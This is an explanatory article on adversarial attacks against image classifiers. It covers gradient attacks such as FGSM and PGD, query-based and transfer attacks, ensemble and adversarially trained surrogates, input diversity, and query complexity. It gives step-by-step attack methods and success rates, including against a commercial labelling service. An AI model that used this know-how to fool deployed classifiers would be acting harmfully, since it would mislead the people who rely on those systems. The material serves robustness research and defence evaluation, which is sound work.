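# White-box and black-box adversarial robustness, and what ensemble diversity does against transfer attacks

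## What do white-box and black-box robustness mean?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture as a list of pixel values, compute a score for each possible class ("cat", "truck"), and output the class with the highest score. White-box robustness is resistance to an attacker who has the network's parameters, the numbers set during training, while black-box robustness is resistance to an attacker who doesn't have them.

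Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. They took photographs that the neural network AlexNet classified correctly and changed them so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberately chosen changes less than a tenth as large left none. The direction of the change therefore matters a great deal, and an attacker has to find one that causes errors.

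### The perturbation budget

Without some limit on the change the exercise would be pointless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that anyone who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, before they test anything. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual definition. Take an image x of class y, and a classifier that computes a score fₖ for each class k. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example if

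argmaxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y,  ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,  and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

These conditions mean that the highest score goes to a wrong class, the change stays within the budget, and the result is still an image, with each of its d values between 0 and 1.

The subscript p denotes the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. Colour values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget allows every value to change by up to 8 at once. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so an ℓ2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

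"Robust" always means robust to a stated set of changes, and neither norm captures everything a person would call a small change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) states that ℓ∞ robustness is not an end goal for secure machine learning. Tramèr and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by 20 degrees and then ran a standard ℓ∞ attack on a network that Mądry's group had trained to resist such attacks. The network's accuracy dropped to 65%.

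### Attacks that follow the gradient

Attackers mainly use the gradient of the loss to find a bad direction. The loss L(θ, x, y) is small when a network with parameters θ confidently assigns image x its correct class y, and large when it does not. Training computes how L changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower L. An attacker instead keeps θ fixed, computes how L changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise L. The rates of change for the pixels form the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which can't be computed exactly without θ.

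The simplest use of it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately.

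Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny steps do so much damage. If its n weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves further. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the shift is about 0.96. Steps of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the output by about 0.02.

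Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM is built for speed and makes no attempt to find the best perturbation. It trusts the slope at x all the way to the edge of the budget, and a network's loss can bend well before that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

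Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For ℓ∞ this is plain clipping. If a pixel value started at 100, the budget is 8 and a step takes the value to 110, the projection sets it back to 108. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the negative of it.)

Extra steps make an attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Any measured robustness is therefore an upper limit, because a stronger attack might still lower it.

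### What each attacker knows

FGSM and PGD as written above are white-box attacks because they need θ. Tramèr and colleagues define a white-box attacker as having access to the architecture, the training algorithm, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. Few real attackers have all this. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that researchers still study white-box attacks because they show how a system performs in the worst case. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows what defence is in place and designs the attack against it.

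A query attacker does not have the target model's parameters but can send it inputs and read its outputs. In a score-based attack, the target returns a score for every class, and the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. In a decision-based attack, the target returns only the predicted label. NIST describes an early decision-based method as a random walk along the boundary between two classes.

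Some query attacks use no gradients, not even estimated ones. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues is a score-based attack that uses random search. In its ℓ∞ version, it first covers the image with vertical stripes, each shifted up or down by ε. It then picks a square patch at a random position, shifts each colour channel in the patch up or down as far as ε allows, and queries the target for new scores. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the next-highest class has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops once the target misclassifies the image.

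A transfer attacker builds the attack without querying the target. The attacker trains or downloads another model, called the surrogate, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the altered inputs to the target. This can work because separately trained models often make mistakes on the same altered inputs.

Some attacks combine querying with transfer by using queries to train a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) start with a small set of images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, and query the target for their labels. They train a substitute on those labels. They then use the substitute's gradients to shift each image in a direction where the substitute's output changes quickly, query the target for labels for the new images, and train again on the enlarged set. After a few rounds, the substitute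 approximates the target's boundaries between classes. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and transfers the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Papernot and colleagues tested this on a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only labels to them, and it misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial examples.

Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the target. NIST reserves the term for an attacker with minimal or no knowledge, and uses "gray-box" for cases between black-box and white-box. In Tramèr and colleagues' work, black-box attackers know the target's architecture and training procedure, and in the experiments they also have its training data. They don't have its parameters, so they can't compute its exact gradient.

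### Three measures

Suppose a target model correctly classifies 90 of 100 unaltered test images, and a white-box attack within the budget makes it misclassify 36 of those 90.

- **Robust accuracy** is the share of all test images that the target still gets right. That is 54 of 100, or 54%. The ten images it got wrong from the start count against it.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. If the attacker works only on the 90 images that the target got right, it is 36 of 90, or 40%.
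- **Transfer rate** is the share of successful attacks on a surrogate that also fool the target. Say the attacker makes altered versions of the same 90 images on a surrogate, 80 of them fool the surrogate, and 20 of those 80 fool the target as well. The transfer rate is 25%.

If no other altered image fools the target, its robust accuracy under this transfer attack is 70 of 100, compared with 54 under the white-box attack. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, a figure reported without naming the attack is almost meaningless.

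The transfer rate also depends on the denominator. Many researchers divide by all the altered images, whether or not these fooled the surrogate, which would make the transfer result 20 of 90, or 22%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of transfer attacks, uses this denominator. In one of its tests, images made with ten gradient steps on a network called ResNet-50 fooled that network 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, another network of the same broad family, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, only 7.5%. Transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate. In the first table of such rates, from Szegedy and colleagues, examples made on the larger of two similar digit classifiers fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while examples made on the smaller one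 fooled the larger 6.6% of the time.

### Training against an attacker

The usual way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most for each image. The outer part is the training, which chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data (𝔼 denotes the average). In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each image in a batch against the current network, then updates θ on the altered images with their correct labels. For the next batch, the attack starts afresh against the updated network. With seven PGD steps, each update takes roughly eight times as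 much computation as in ordinary training.

The inner maximum in the formula covers every perturbation in the budget, regardless of what an attacker knows. A network whose true worst-case loss was close to zero would therefore resist both white-box and black-box attacks. But PGD only approximates that maximum, and training leaves the loss well above zero on anything harder than handwritten digits.

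### Combining several models

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, whose outputs are combined into one prediction by averaging or voting. With averaging, the ensemble's score for a class is the mean of the members' scores, F(x) = (1/M) Σ fₘ(x) for M members, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest mean. With voting, each member predicts one class, and the ensemble predicts the most common one. The two methods can give different results. For example, if three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, with the remainder on "dog", voting yields "cat" by two to one, but averaging yields "dog" because the mean for "cat" is 0.40.

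In that example, if the members' scores are averaged, one member pushed to a very confident wrong answer can outweigh two that are mildly right, whereas an attacker must fool two of the three members to change a majority vote. The vote count also changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker who has every member's parameters can get around this by running PGD on the averaged scores, exactly as on a single network.

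Evaluating an ensemble requires two separate transfer rates. The transfer rate among members is how often an attack built on one member fools another. The transfer rate onto the ensemble is how often an attack built on outside surrogates fools the combined answer. It is easy to measure only the rate among members and mistakenly treat it as the rate onto the ensemble.

### AutoAttack

A weak attack makes any defence look good, so researchers needed a common test whose strength did not depend on how hard a defence's designers had tried to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced such a test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that use different loss functions and halve their step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest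 change that causes a mistake. These three are white-box. The fourth, the Square Attack, is black-box and limited to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. This matters because attacks of similar strength often succeed on different images. Against one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% individually, and 29.35% together. The defence's designers had reported 58.6%.

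Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it has become standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models. Each result is the worst case over three white-box attacks and one query attack. None of the four is a transfer attack, so resistance to examples built on other models has to be tested separately.

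## Why do attacks made on one model fool another?

A transferred attack works when a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. The two models don't have to agree closely, and a pair of linear models shows exactly how much agreement the attacker needs.

### The angle between two gradients

Suppose two models each compute a score from a picture x and label it "cat" if the score is positive. The surrogate's score is u·x and the target's is w·x, where the weight vectors u and w both have length 1 and meet at an angle θ. The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, so an attacker who wants to make the surrogate misclassify a cat picture moves the picture a distance ε in the direction −u. This lowers the surrogate's score by ε and the target's by ε(u·w) = ε cos θ.

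Let the target's score for the picture be 0.5 (its margin) and let the ℓ2 budget be ε = 1. A white-box attacker who moves along −w needs only half the budget to bring the score to zero, and the full budget brings it to −0.5. A transfer attacker who moves at an angle θ to −w lowers the score by only cos θ, so the attack succeeds only if θ is under 60°. At 70° the score falls by 0.34, and the target still classifies the picture as "cat". The target is equally fragile in both cases, but the transfer attack fails because its direction is too far from −w.

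An angle of sixty degrees is close for two directions with thousands of coordinates. Two random directions in the space of CIFAR-10 pictures typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so they are about one degree from perpendicular.

Several surrogates can make up for poor alignment. Suppose an attacker has k of them, each with a gradient of length 1, and every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.3, including each surrogate's with the target's. The sum of the k gradients has a dot product of 0.3k with the target's gradient. Its squared length is k + 0.3k(k − 1), from k vectors of length 1 and k(k − 1) cross terms of 0.3. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the cosine between the averaged direction and the target's gradient:

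cos θₖ = 0.3√k / √(1 + 0.3(k − 1)).

With one surrogate, this value is 0.30 and the attack fails. It rises to 0.44 with four surrogates and 0.497 with eleven. Adding a twelfth raises it to 0.501, which moves the picture across the boundary.

Averaging helps because each gradient has a part in common with all the others and a private part. The private parts largely cancel, while the common part adds up. But the target has a private part too, which no surrogate contains, so the cosine never gets past √0.3, about 0.55, however many surrogates the attacker collects. A picture with a margin of 0.6 would survive all of them and still fall to a white-box attacker. (Designers of diverse ensembles try to shrink the common part.)

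Real networks have curved losses and gradients of different lengths, but the same reasoning still holds over a short enough distance. A step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about ε‖∇L‖ cos θ, where ∇L is the target's gradient. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear approximation of this kind to bound the success of a transferred attack. It identifies three quantities that matter: the size of the target's gradient, the alignment between the two gradients, and the variance of the surrogate's loss, meaning how irregular a surface the attacker has to climb. The paper tests these on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. Consistent with the theory, attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients were at a smaller angle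 to the target's, and targets with smaller gradients were harder to fool.

The target's robustness to white-box and transfer attacks can differ because of how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's and how irregular the surrogate's loss surface is. Small gradients in the target can't explain the difference, because they also protect it against white-box attacks.

### What do the models have in common?

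The linear example assumes a common part. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to measure its size in trained networks by counting how many perpendicular directions fool two models at once. Their method uses the fact that the squared cosines between a gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. At most 1/α² of those directions can therefore have a cosine of α or more. If a cosine of 0.15 is enough for a successful attack, up to 44 perpendicular directions can succeed.

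For two fully connected digit classifiers, with changes of ℓ2 length 5, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks, the type that long dominated image classification, shared far fewer directions. An average of 15 fooled the surrogate and only 2 of those also fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

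One study measured how far apart the surrogate and target models' decision boundaries lie. A digit moved in an adversarial direction crossed the surrogate's boundary after 1.64 units on average, and the target's boundary was typically within about 0.32 units of that point. A change of length 5 goes past both. An attack that stops just past the surrogate's boundary may well fall short of the target's, so attackers who want transfer try to make the surrogate misclassify with high confidence and use the largest change allowed.

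The step size also helps with an apparent contradiction in larger networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that their gradients were almost perpendicular. Attacks transferred between them anyway. But these attacks used far larger changes than the surrogate alone required. A root-mean-square change under 2, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, could fool the surrogate, and such small changes transferred poorly. The ones that transferred well averaged about 23. If the target's margin is similar to the surrogate's, a step more than eleven times the margin needs a cosine of only about 0.09 in the linear picture, an angle of 85°. So "almost perpendicular" can be aligned enough. (A many-step attack also leaves the starting gradient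 behind, so the angle at the original picture is only a rough guide.)

Liu and colleagues also mapped the labels that the five networks assigned on a plane around one photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis. The regions where the networks were correct had closely matching outlines, and along the gradient the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". VGG-16's region had a small hole that the others lacked, so an attack that landed there would fool only VGG-16.

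One possible reason that separately trained networks have similar decision boundaries is the data. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models without using a surrogate, by shifting each handwritten 3 or 7 an ℓ2 distance of 4 towards the average picture of the other class. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. They proved that the shift must fool a model on some inputs if the model's final weights line up well enough with the difference between the class averages and its internal features preserve the shift. The convolutional network didn't meet the second condition. The shift leaves a faint trace of the other digit in some pictures, so the models were partly responding to something a person can see.

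*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes a more general explanation. It argues that data sets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class of new pictures but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks trained on the same kind of data learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses them in one network also reverses them in the others.

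The researchers altered training pictures so that a ResNet-50 misclassified each one, then labelled each picture with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures look like mislabelled photographs. Non-robust features are the only patterns that match these labels and also hold in ordinary pictures. The researchers then trained five network architectures on this set. The architectures that learned most from it, measured by accuracy on ordinary test pictures, were also fooled most readily by attacks built on the ResNet-50. The non-robust features account predicts this result, but five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

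Researchers dispute how general these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them in networks that learn without labels, for instance by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture, and found them of little use. They describe the features as shortcuts that belong to one way of training. This is consistent with the explanation of transfer between ordinary classifiers, which all learn from labels, but it suggests that a shared training method may matter as much as shared data.

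### Fitting the surrogate too closely

The remaining factor that Demontis and colleagues identify, the irregularity of the surrogate's loss, explains why an attack that is stronger on the surrogate can be weaker on other models. In the review by Wang and colleagues, the single-step FGSM attack fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate only 49% of the time, while the ten-step attack almost never failed on it. Yet FGSM did better than the ten-step attack on VGG-16 (55% against 37%) and on the vision transformer (12% against 8%).

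In ten steps, an attack can find peaks in the loss that are specific to one surrogate. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a complex model whose loss has many small peaks. The attack stops at one of these peaks, which is missing even from the same kind of model trained on different data. Simpler models usually make better surrogates because their losses are smoother.

If this is right, smoothing the attacker's path should improve transfer, and it does. One method adds momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients. In the same review, this raised the ten-step attack's success to 58% on VGG-16 and 15% on the transformer. Another method uses momentum too, but averages the gradient over many nearby pictures instead of taking it at a single point, and it reached 71% and 32%. Success on the surrogate stayed above 99% throughout, so an evaluator couldn't have used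 it to choose between the attacks.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

Averaging over several models should remove more of what is specific to each, as in the linear example, than averaging over nearby pictures, which smooths out one model's irregularities. Liu and colleagues introduced attacks that average over models. They held out each of their five networks in turn and attacked the average of the other four's class probabilities.

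When the attack used one surrogate, the other networks still classified between 5% and 39% of the altered pictures correctly. With four surrogates, the held-out network classified between 0% and 6% correctly, and the changes were smaller (a root-mean-square size of about 17 instead of 23). The difference was greater for targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks using one surrogate produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time. With four surrogates, the success rate ranged from 11% on GoogLeNet to 46% on ResNet-50. The changes in these four-surrogate attacks were larger, around 30, but making the single-surrogate changes larger had not increased their success rate.

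The attack also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data were unknown to the attackers. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the photograph to 57% of the targeted images built on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those built on four networks. The share given a label close to the intended one rose from 2% to 18%. These results were striking for 2016, but they rest on 100 photographs and on larger changes than researchers now usually allow. The common ImageNet budget of 16/255 limits the root-mean-square change to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

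*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives a later theory of what makes a set of surrogates good. It relates transfer to how flat the loss is where the attack ends up and how close that point is to each surrogate's own peak in loss. An attack that ends in a flat region near all the peaks exploits a weakness that the surrogates share and that other models probably have too.

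Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the target as one more draw from the population of models that the surrogates came from. An altered picture is then good to the extent that its average loss over that whole population is high. They define the transferability error as the gap between this average and the highest average that any picture within the budget could reach. With squared loss, the average splits in two:

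𝔼[(f(x) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var f(x).

Here y is the correct answer, f(x) is one model's output, and f̄(x) is the mean output over the population. Yao and colleagues call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. Since the two add up to the average loss, raising either one lowers the transferability error.

The identity is correct, but a high average loss doesn't always mean that many models were fooled. Suppose the correct answer is +1 and a model is right whenever its output is positive. If two models both output −1, the attack has fooled both, and the average loss is 4 with no variance. If one outputs +1 and the other −3, the mean output is the same, but the variance adds 4 and the average loss doubles to 8, even though the attack has fooled only one model.

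Yao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that diversity has a small effect. For each of three data sets, they trained 54 small networks (six architectures, three ways of altering the training images and three strengths of regularization) and attacked a separately trained ResNet-18. Attacks succeeded more often as they added surrogates, up to 18 at once. But the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. On CIFAR-10, it was about a hundred times smaller as they added surrogates, and it sometimes fell while success kept rising. They also prove an upper bound on the error that tightens with more surrogates, simpler surrogates and less dependence between them. This bound is more consistent with a benefit from the number of surrogates than with a large effect of variance.

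Variance in outputs is a different thing from difference in gradients, though, and the linear example shows that difference in gradients can matter a lot. Let the surrogates have a cosine of a with each other and b with the target. The averaged direction then has a cosine of b√k/√(1 + a(k − 1)) with the target's gradient, and the limit for large k is b/√a. With the same margin of 0.5 and budget of 1:

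| Cosine between surrogates (a) | Cosine with the target (b) | Surrogates needed | Limit of the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | no number suffices | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | no number suffices | 0.32 |

Surrogates that differ from each other help a great deal if each is still as close to the target, but they are useless if they differ from the target as much as they do from each other. An attacker who adds unfamiliar architectures to the pool can't tell in advance which will happen.

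### TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of surrogate choice. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 15 attacks and 11 target models. In some settings the surrogates come from the same family of architectures as the target, in others they come from different families, and in others the target is a robust model.

Brau and colleagues found that the choice of surrogates mattered more than the choice of attack. Attacks made on surrogates from the target's own family transferred well, and success dropped sharply when the families differed. They conclude that similarity between surrogates and target accounts for most of the gains that earlier papers credited to clever algorithms. This pattern looks like the bottom row of the table above, although they measured success rates, not angles.

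Many of these attacks also query the target. They start with equal weights on the surrogates, build an altered image on the weighted ensemble, send it to the target, and use the answer to shift weight towards the surrogates that seem most like the target. The published versions use between 3 and 20 surrogates, and their papers report high success after only a few queries. Brau and colleagues compared them with a plain average with fixed weights and found that adjusting the weights brought no improvement in any setting. Queries did help when the attacker used them much more crudely, only to check whether an attempt had worked.

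A few queries to the target model help mainly because the attacker can use them to decide when to stop. This doesn't apply to attacks like Square Attack, which make thousands of queries and need no surrogate.

An attacker may not need several models. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li et al., 2025) perturbs the parameters and internal representations of a single surrogate, which in effect turns it into many slightly different models. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this attack beat the best earlier method by 19.1 percentage points in a comparison that included ensemble attacks.

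### Adversarially trained surrogates

A surrogate that is itself hard to attack sounds like a poor choice, but on ImageNet it is often the best one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, assembled 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For the transfer tests they used eight of these models as surrogates and sixteen larger ones as targets, with 2,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 16/255. The targets' average accuracy on the altered pictures was as follows:

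| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained | 27% | 13% |

Lower accuracy means a more successful attack, so adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks in both columns. Their advantage was 6 points against standard targets and 35 points against adversarially trained ones. (Comparing across the bottom row is less safe, because Awad and colleagues counted every picture, and adversarially trained networks usually get more of them wrong before any attack.) The pattern held when surrogate and target came from different architecture families. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also reports that transfer depends strongly on how well the surrogate's robustness matches the target's.

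The difference between private and shared features likely explains why attacks made on an adversarially trained network transfer better than attacks made on a standard one. A standard network has many weaknesses that tiny changes can exploit, and an attack will use whichever is nearest, even if no other network has it. Adversarial training removes many of these weaknesses. To fool the trained network, an attack has to alter patterns that take a larger change to disturb, and other networks tend to rely on those patterns too.

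Some robustness in the surrogate helps attacks transfer, but too much can reduce the benefit. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 surrogates trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0 (standard), 0.1 (slightly robust) and 1 (more robust). Against Xception, a convolutional network, the attack produced the chosen label 46% of the time from the standard surrogate, 77% from the slightly robust one and 56% from the more robust one. Attacks on a vision transformer worked best from the more robust surrogate, with rates of 4%, 33% and 36%. The same was true for CLIP, which was trained quite differently, to match pictures with captions. Its rates were 0.4%, 11% and 27%.

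Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate starts to ignore non-robust features that standard targets still use, so attacks built on it don't alter those features. To check for overlap in features more directly, they altered images to produce a chosen pattern in the surrogate's last internal layer and looked for the corresponding effect in other networks. The effect transferred much better from slightly robust surrogates than from standard or very robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that a little robustness might help this much because robust and non-robust features are entangled, so a change that looks like noise to a person can still be tied to features with a visible meaning.

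Robust surrogates don't always transfer better. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) used a momentum attack against standard ImageNet networks. Attacks made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 44% for those made on a standard one. The order reversed on CIFAR-10, where a standard ResNet-18 reached 84% and two adversarially trained surrogates reached only 29% and 25%. The data sets, models and budgets all differ between these tests, but the CIFAR-10 results are what one would expect if those surrogates were much more robust than is useful for attacking standard targets.

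### When random resizing helps

Jiang and Chen mainly study a technique, often called "input diversity", that most transfer attacks now include by default. Before computing each gradient, the attacker, with some probability, shrinks the picture by a random amount and pads it back to its original size at a random position. Over many steps, the attack has to work on many versions of the picture, so it depends less on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels.

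On ImageNet, applying this at every step raised the standard ResNet-50's average success on four standard targets from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered the adversarially trained ResNet-50's from 76.0% to 65.7%. The adversarially trained model's success fell on all four targets, with drops ranging from about 5 points on Inception-v3 to 16 on ConvNeXt. It was still the stronger surrogate.

On CIFAR-10, resizing cost the robust surrogates 7 to 8 points. The standard surrogate gained about 4 points when the attacker resized 40% of the time and almost nothing when the attacker resized at every step. On CIFAR-100, resizing changed the results by at most 1.5 points, and the reversal didn't appear.

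Jiang and Chen explain the difference as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Resizing shifts the gradient away from the true one by a similar amount in both kinds of surrogate. A standard network's gradient is noisy, and averaging over resized copies removes enough noise to outweigh this distortion. An adversarially trained network's gradient has little noise to remove, so averaging brings almost no benefit to offset the distortion. Their measurements of bias and variance fit this explanation, but they offer it only as a candidate because their simplified linear model of resizing describes the real gradients poorly.

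They also devised a quick check for deciding whether to resize, based on how steady a surrogate's gradient is around an unaltered image. They fixed the check's predictions before testing them. It correctly predicted whether resizing would help or hurt the attack for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100. It had no measured advantage over knowing how the surrogate was trained. When testing a defence, it is safer to run the attack both with and without resizing and report the stronger attack's result, because resizing with a robust surrogate can make the defence look better than it is.

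## Are the two kinds of robustness distinct in principle?

A network can survive a transferred attack and still fall to a white-box one, as the linear target did when the surrogate's gradient was 70° off. Someone who calls the two kinds of robustness distinct might mean any of three things:

- the two attackers face different sets of adversarial examples;
- one model can beat another against white-box attackers and lose to it against black-box attackers;
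- the two attackers call for different defences.

White-box and black-box attackers face the same adversarial examples. Whether an altered image is adversarial depends on the model, the correct class and the perturbation budget, not on what the attacker knows. Knowledge affects only which adversarial examples an attacker can find. As a result, models can rank differently against the two attackers, and some defences can stop only one of them.

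### The risk inequality

Let f be a classifier, h(x) the correct class of an input x, and X an input drawn at random. The worst-case adversarial risk is the probability that some change within the budget fools f:

AR(f, ε) = ℙ[ f(X + δ) ≠ h(X) for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

An actual attacker follows a perturbation rule p, which turns each input x into an altered input p(x) at most ε away. The risk under that rule is

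AR(f, p) = ℙ[ f(p(X)) ≠ h(X) ].

Both definitions come from Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. If the rule p fools f on some input x, then the change δ = p(x) − x is within the budget and fools f too. Every input that counts towards the risk under p therefore also counts towards the worst-case risk:

AR(f, p) ≤ AR(f, ε).

The two risks are equal if the attack rule p picks a successful change wherever one exists, which generally requires full knowledge of the model f. If the worst-case risk is 5%, no black-box attacker with the same budget can fool the model on more than 5% of inputs. But a low risk under one attack rule does not guarantee a low worst-case risk.

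The target in the earlier example gets 54 of 100 test images right under a white-box attack and 70 under a transferred one. The transferred attack is a rule with AR(f, p) = 0.30. The white-box attack is also a rule, so its 46 errors show only that the worst-case risk AR(f, ε) is at least 0.46. A poor white-box attack can cause fewer errors than a black-box one, which is why Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend their Square Attack for models with misleading gradients. The inequality still holds in such a case, because the white-box attack has not reached the worst case.

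The inequality also allows two models to rank differently under white-box and black-box attacks. Suppose the worst-case risk is 50% for model A and 60% for model B, while a certain transferred attack fools A on 40% of inputs and B on 10%. A is better against a perfect white-box attacker, but B is better against this black-box one. If A's worst-case risk were 8%, however, A would be better against both, because the transferred attack could fool it on at most 8% of inputs.

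Lowering the worst-case risk far enough therefore defends against every attacker. Djilani and colleagues found that simple adversarial training stopped most state-of-the-art black-box attacks, whose designers had usually tested them on targets without such training. Making adversarial examples harder to find is a different kind of defence, which works only against attackers who lack some piece of knowledge.

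### How many queries does an attacker need?

Black-box risk depends on the rule p, and an attacker who can query the target can improve that rule. Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries.

In their model, a learning algorithm trains a two-class classifier on m random examples. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the algorithm, the distribution of the data and the correct answers, but not the particular examples used in training. The attacker may send the classifier up to q inputs, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and sees only the predicted class. The queries then stop, and the attacker must commit to one rule p for all inputs. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can achieve

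AR(f, p) ≥ ½ AR(f, ε)

for at least 99% of training sets. In other words, it is the number of queries needed to do half the damage of a perfect white-box attacker.

The definition follows the attack by Papernot and colleagues, who queried a target to train a surrogate and then worked from the surrogate alone. It doesn't measure how many queries an attack needs if, like Square Attack, it makes new queries for every image. An attacker who trains surrogates without querying the target counts as using no queries.

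If the attacker also knows the training examples, and the algorithm is deterministic, the query complexity is zero. The attacker runs the algorithm on the same examples, gets an exact copy of the classifier, and searches the copy for adversarial examples. Any protection has to come from something the attacker can't reproduce, either the training data or random numbers used in training. For a network trained on a public data set such as CIFAR-10, only the random numbers, such as those that set the starting parameters, can provide that protection.

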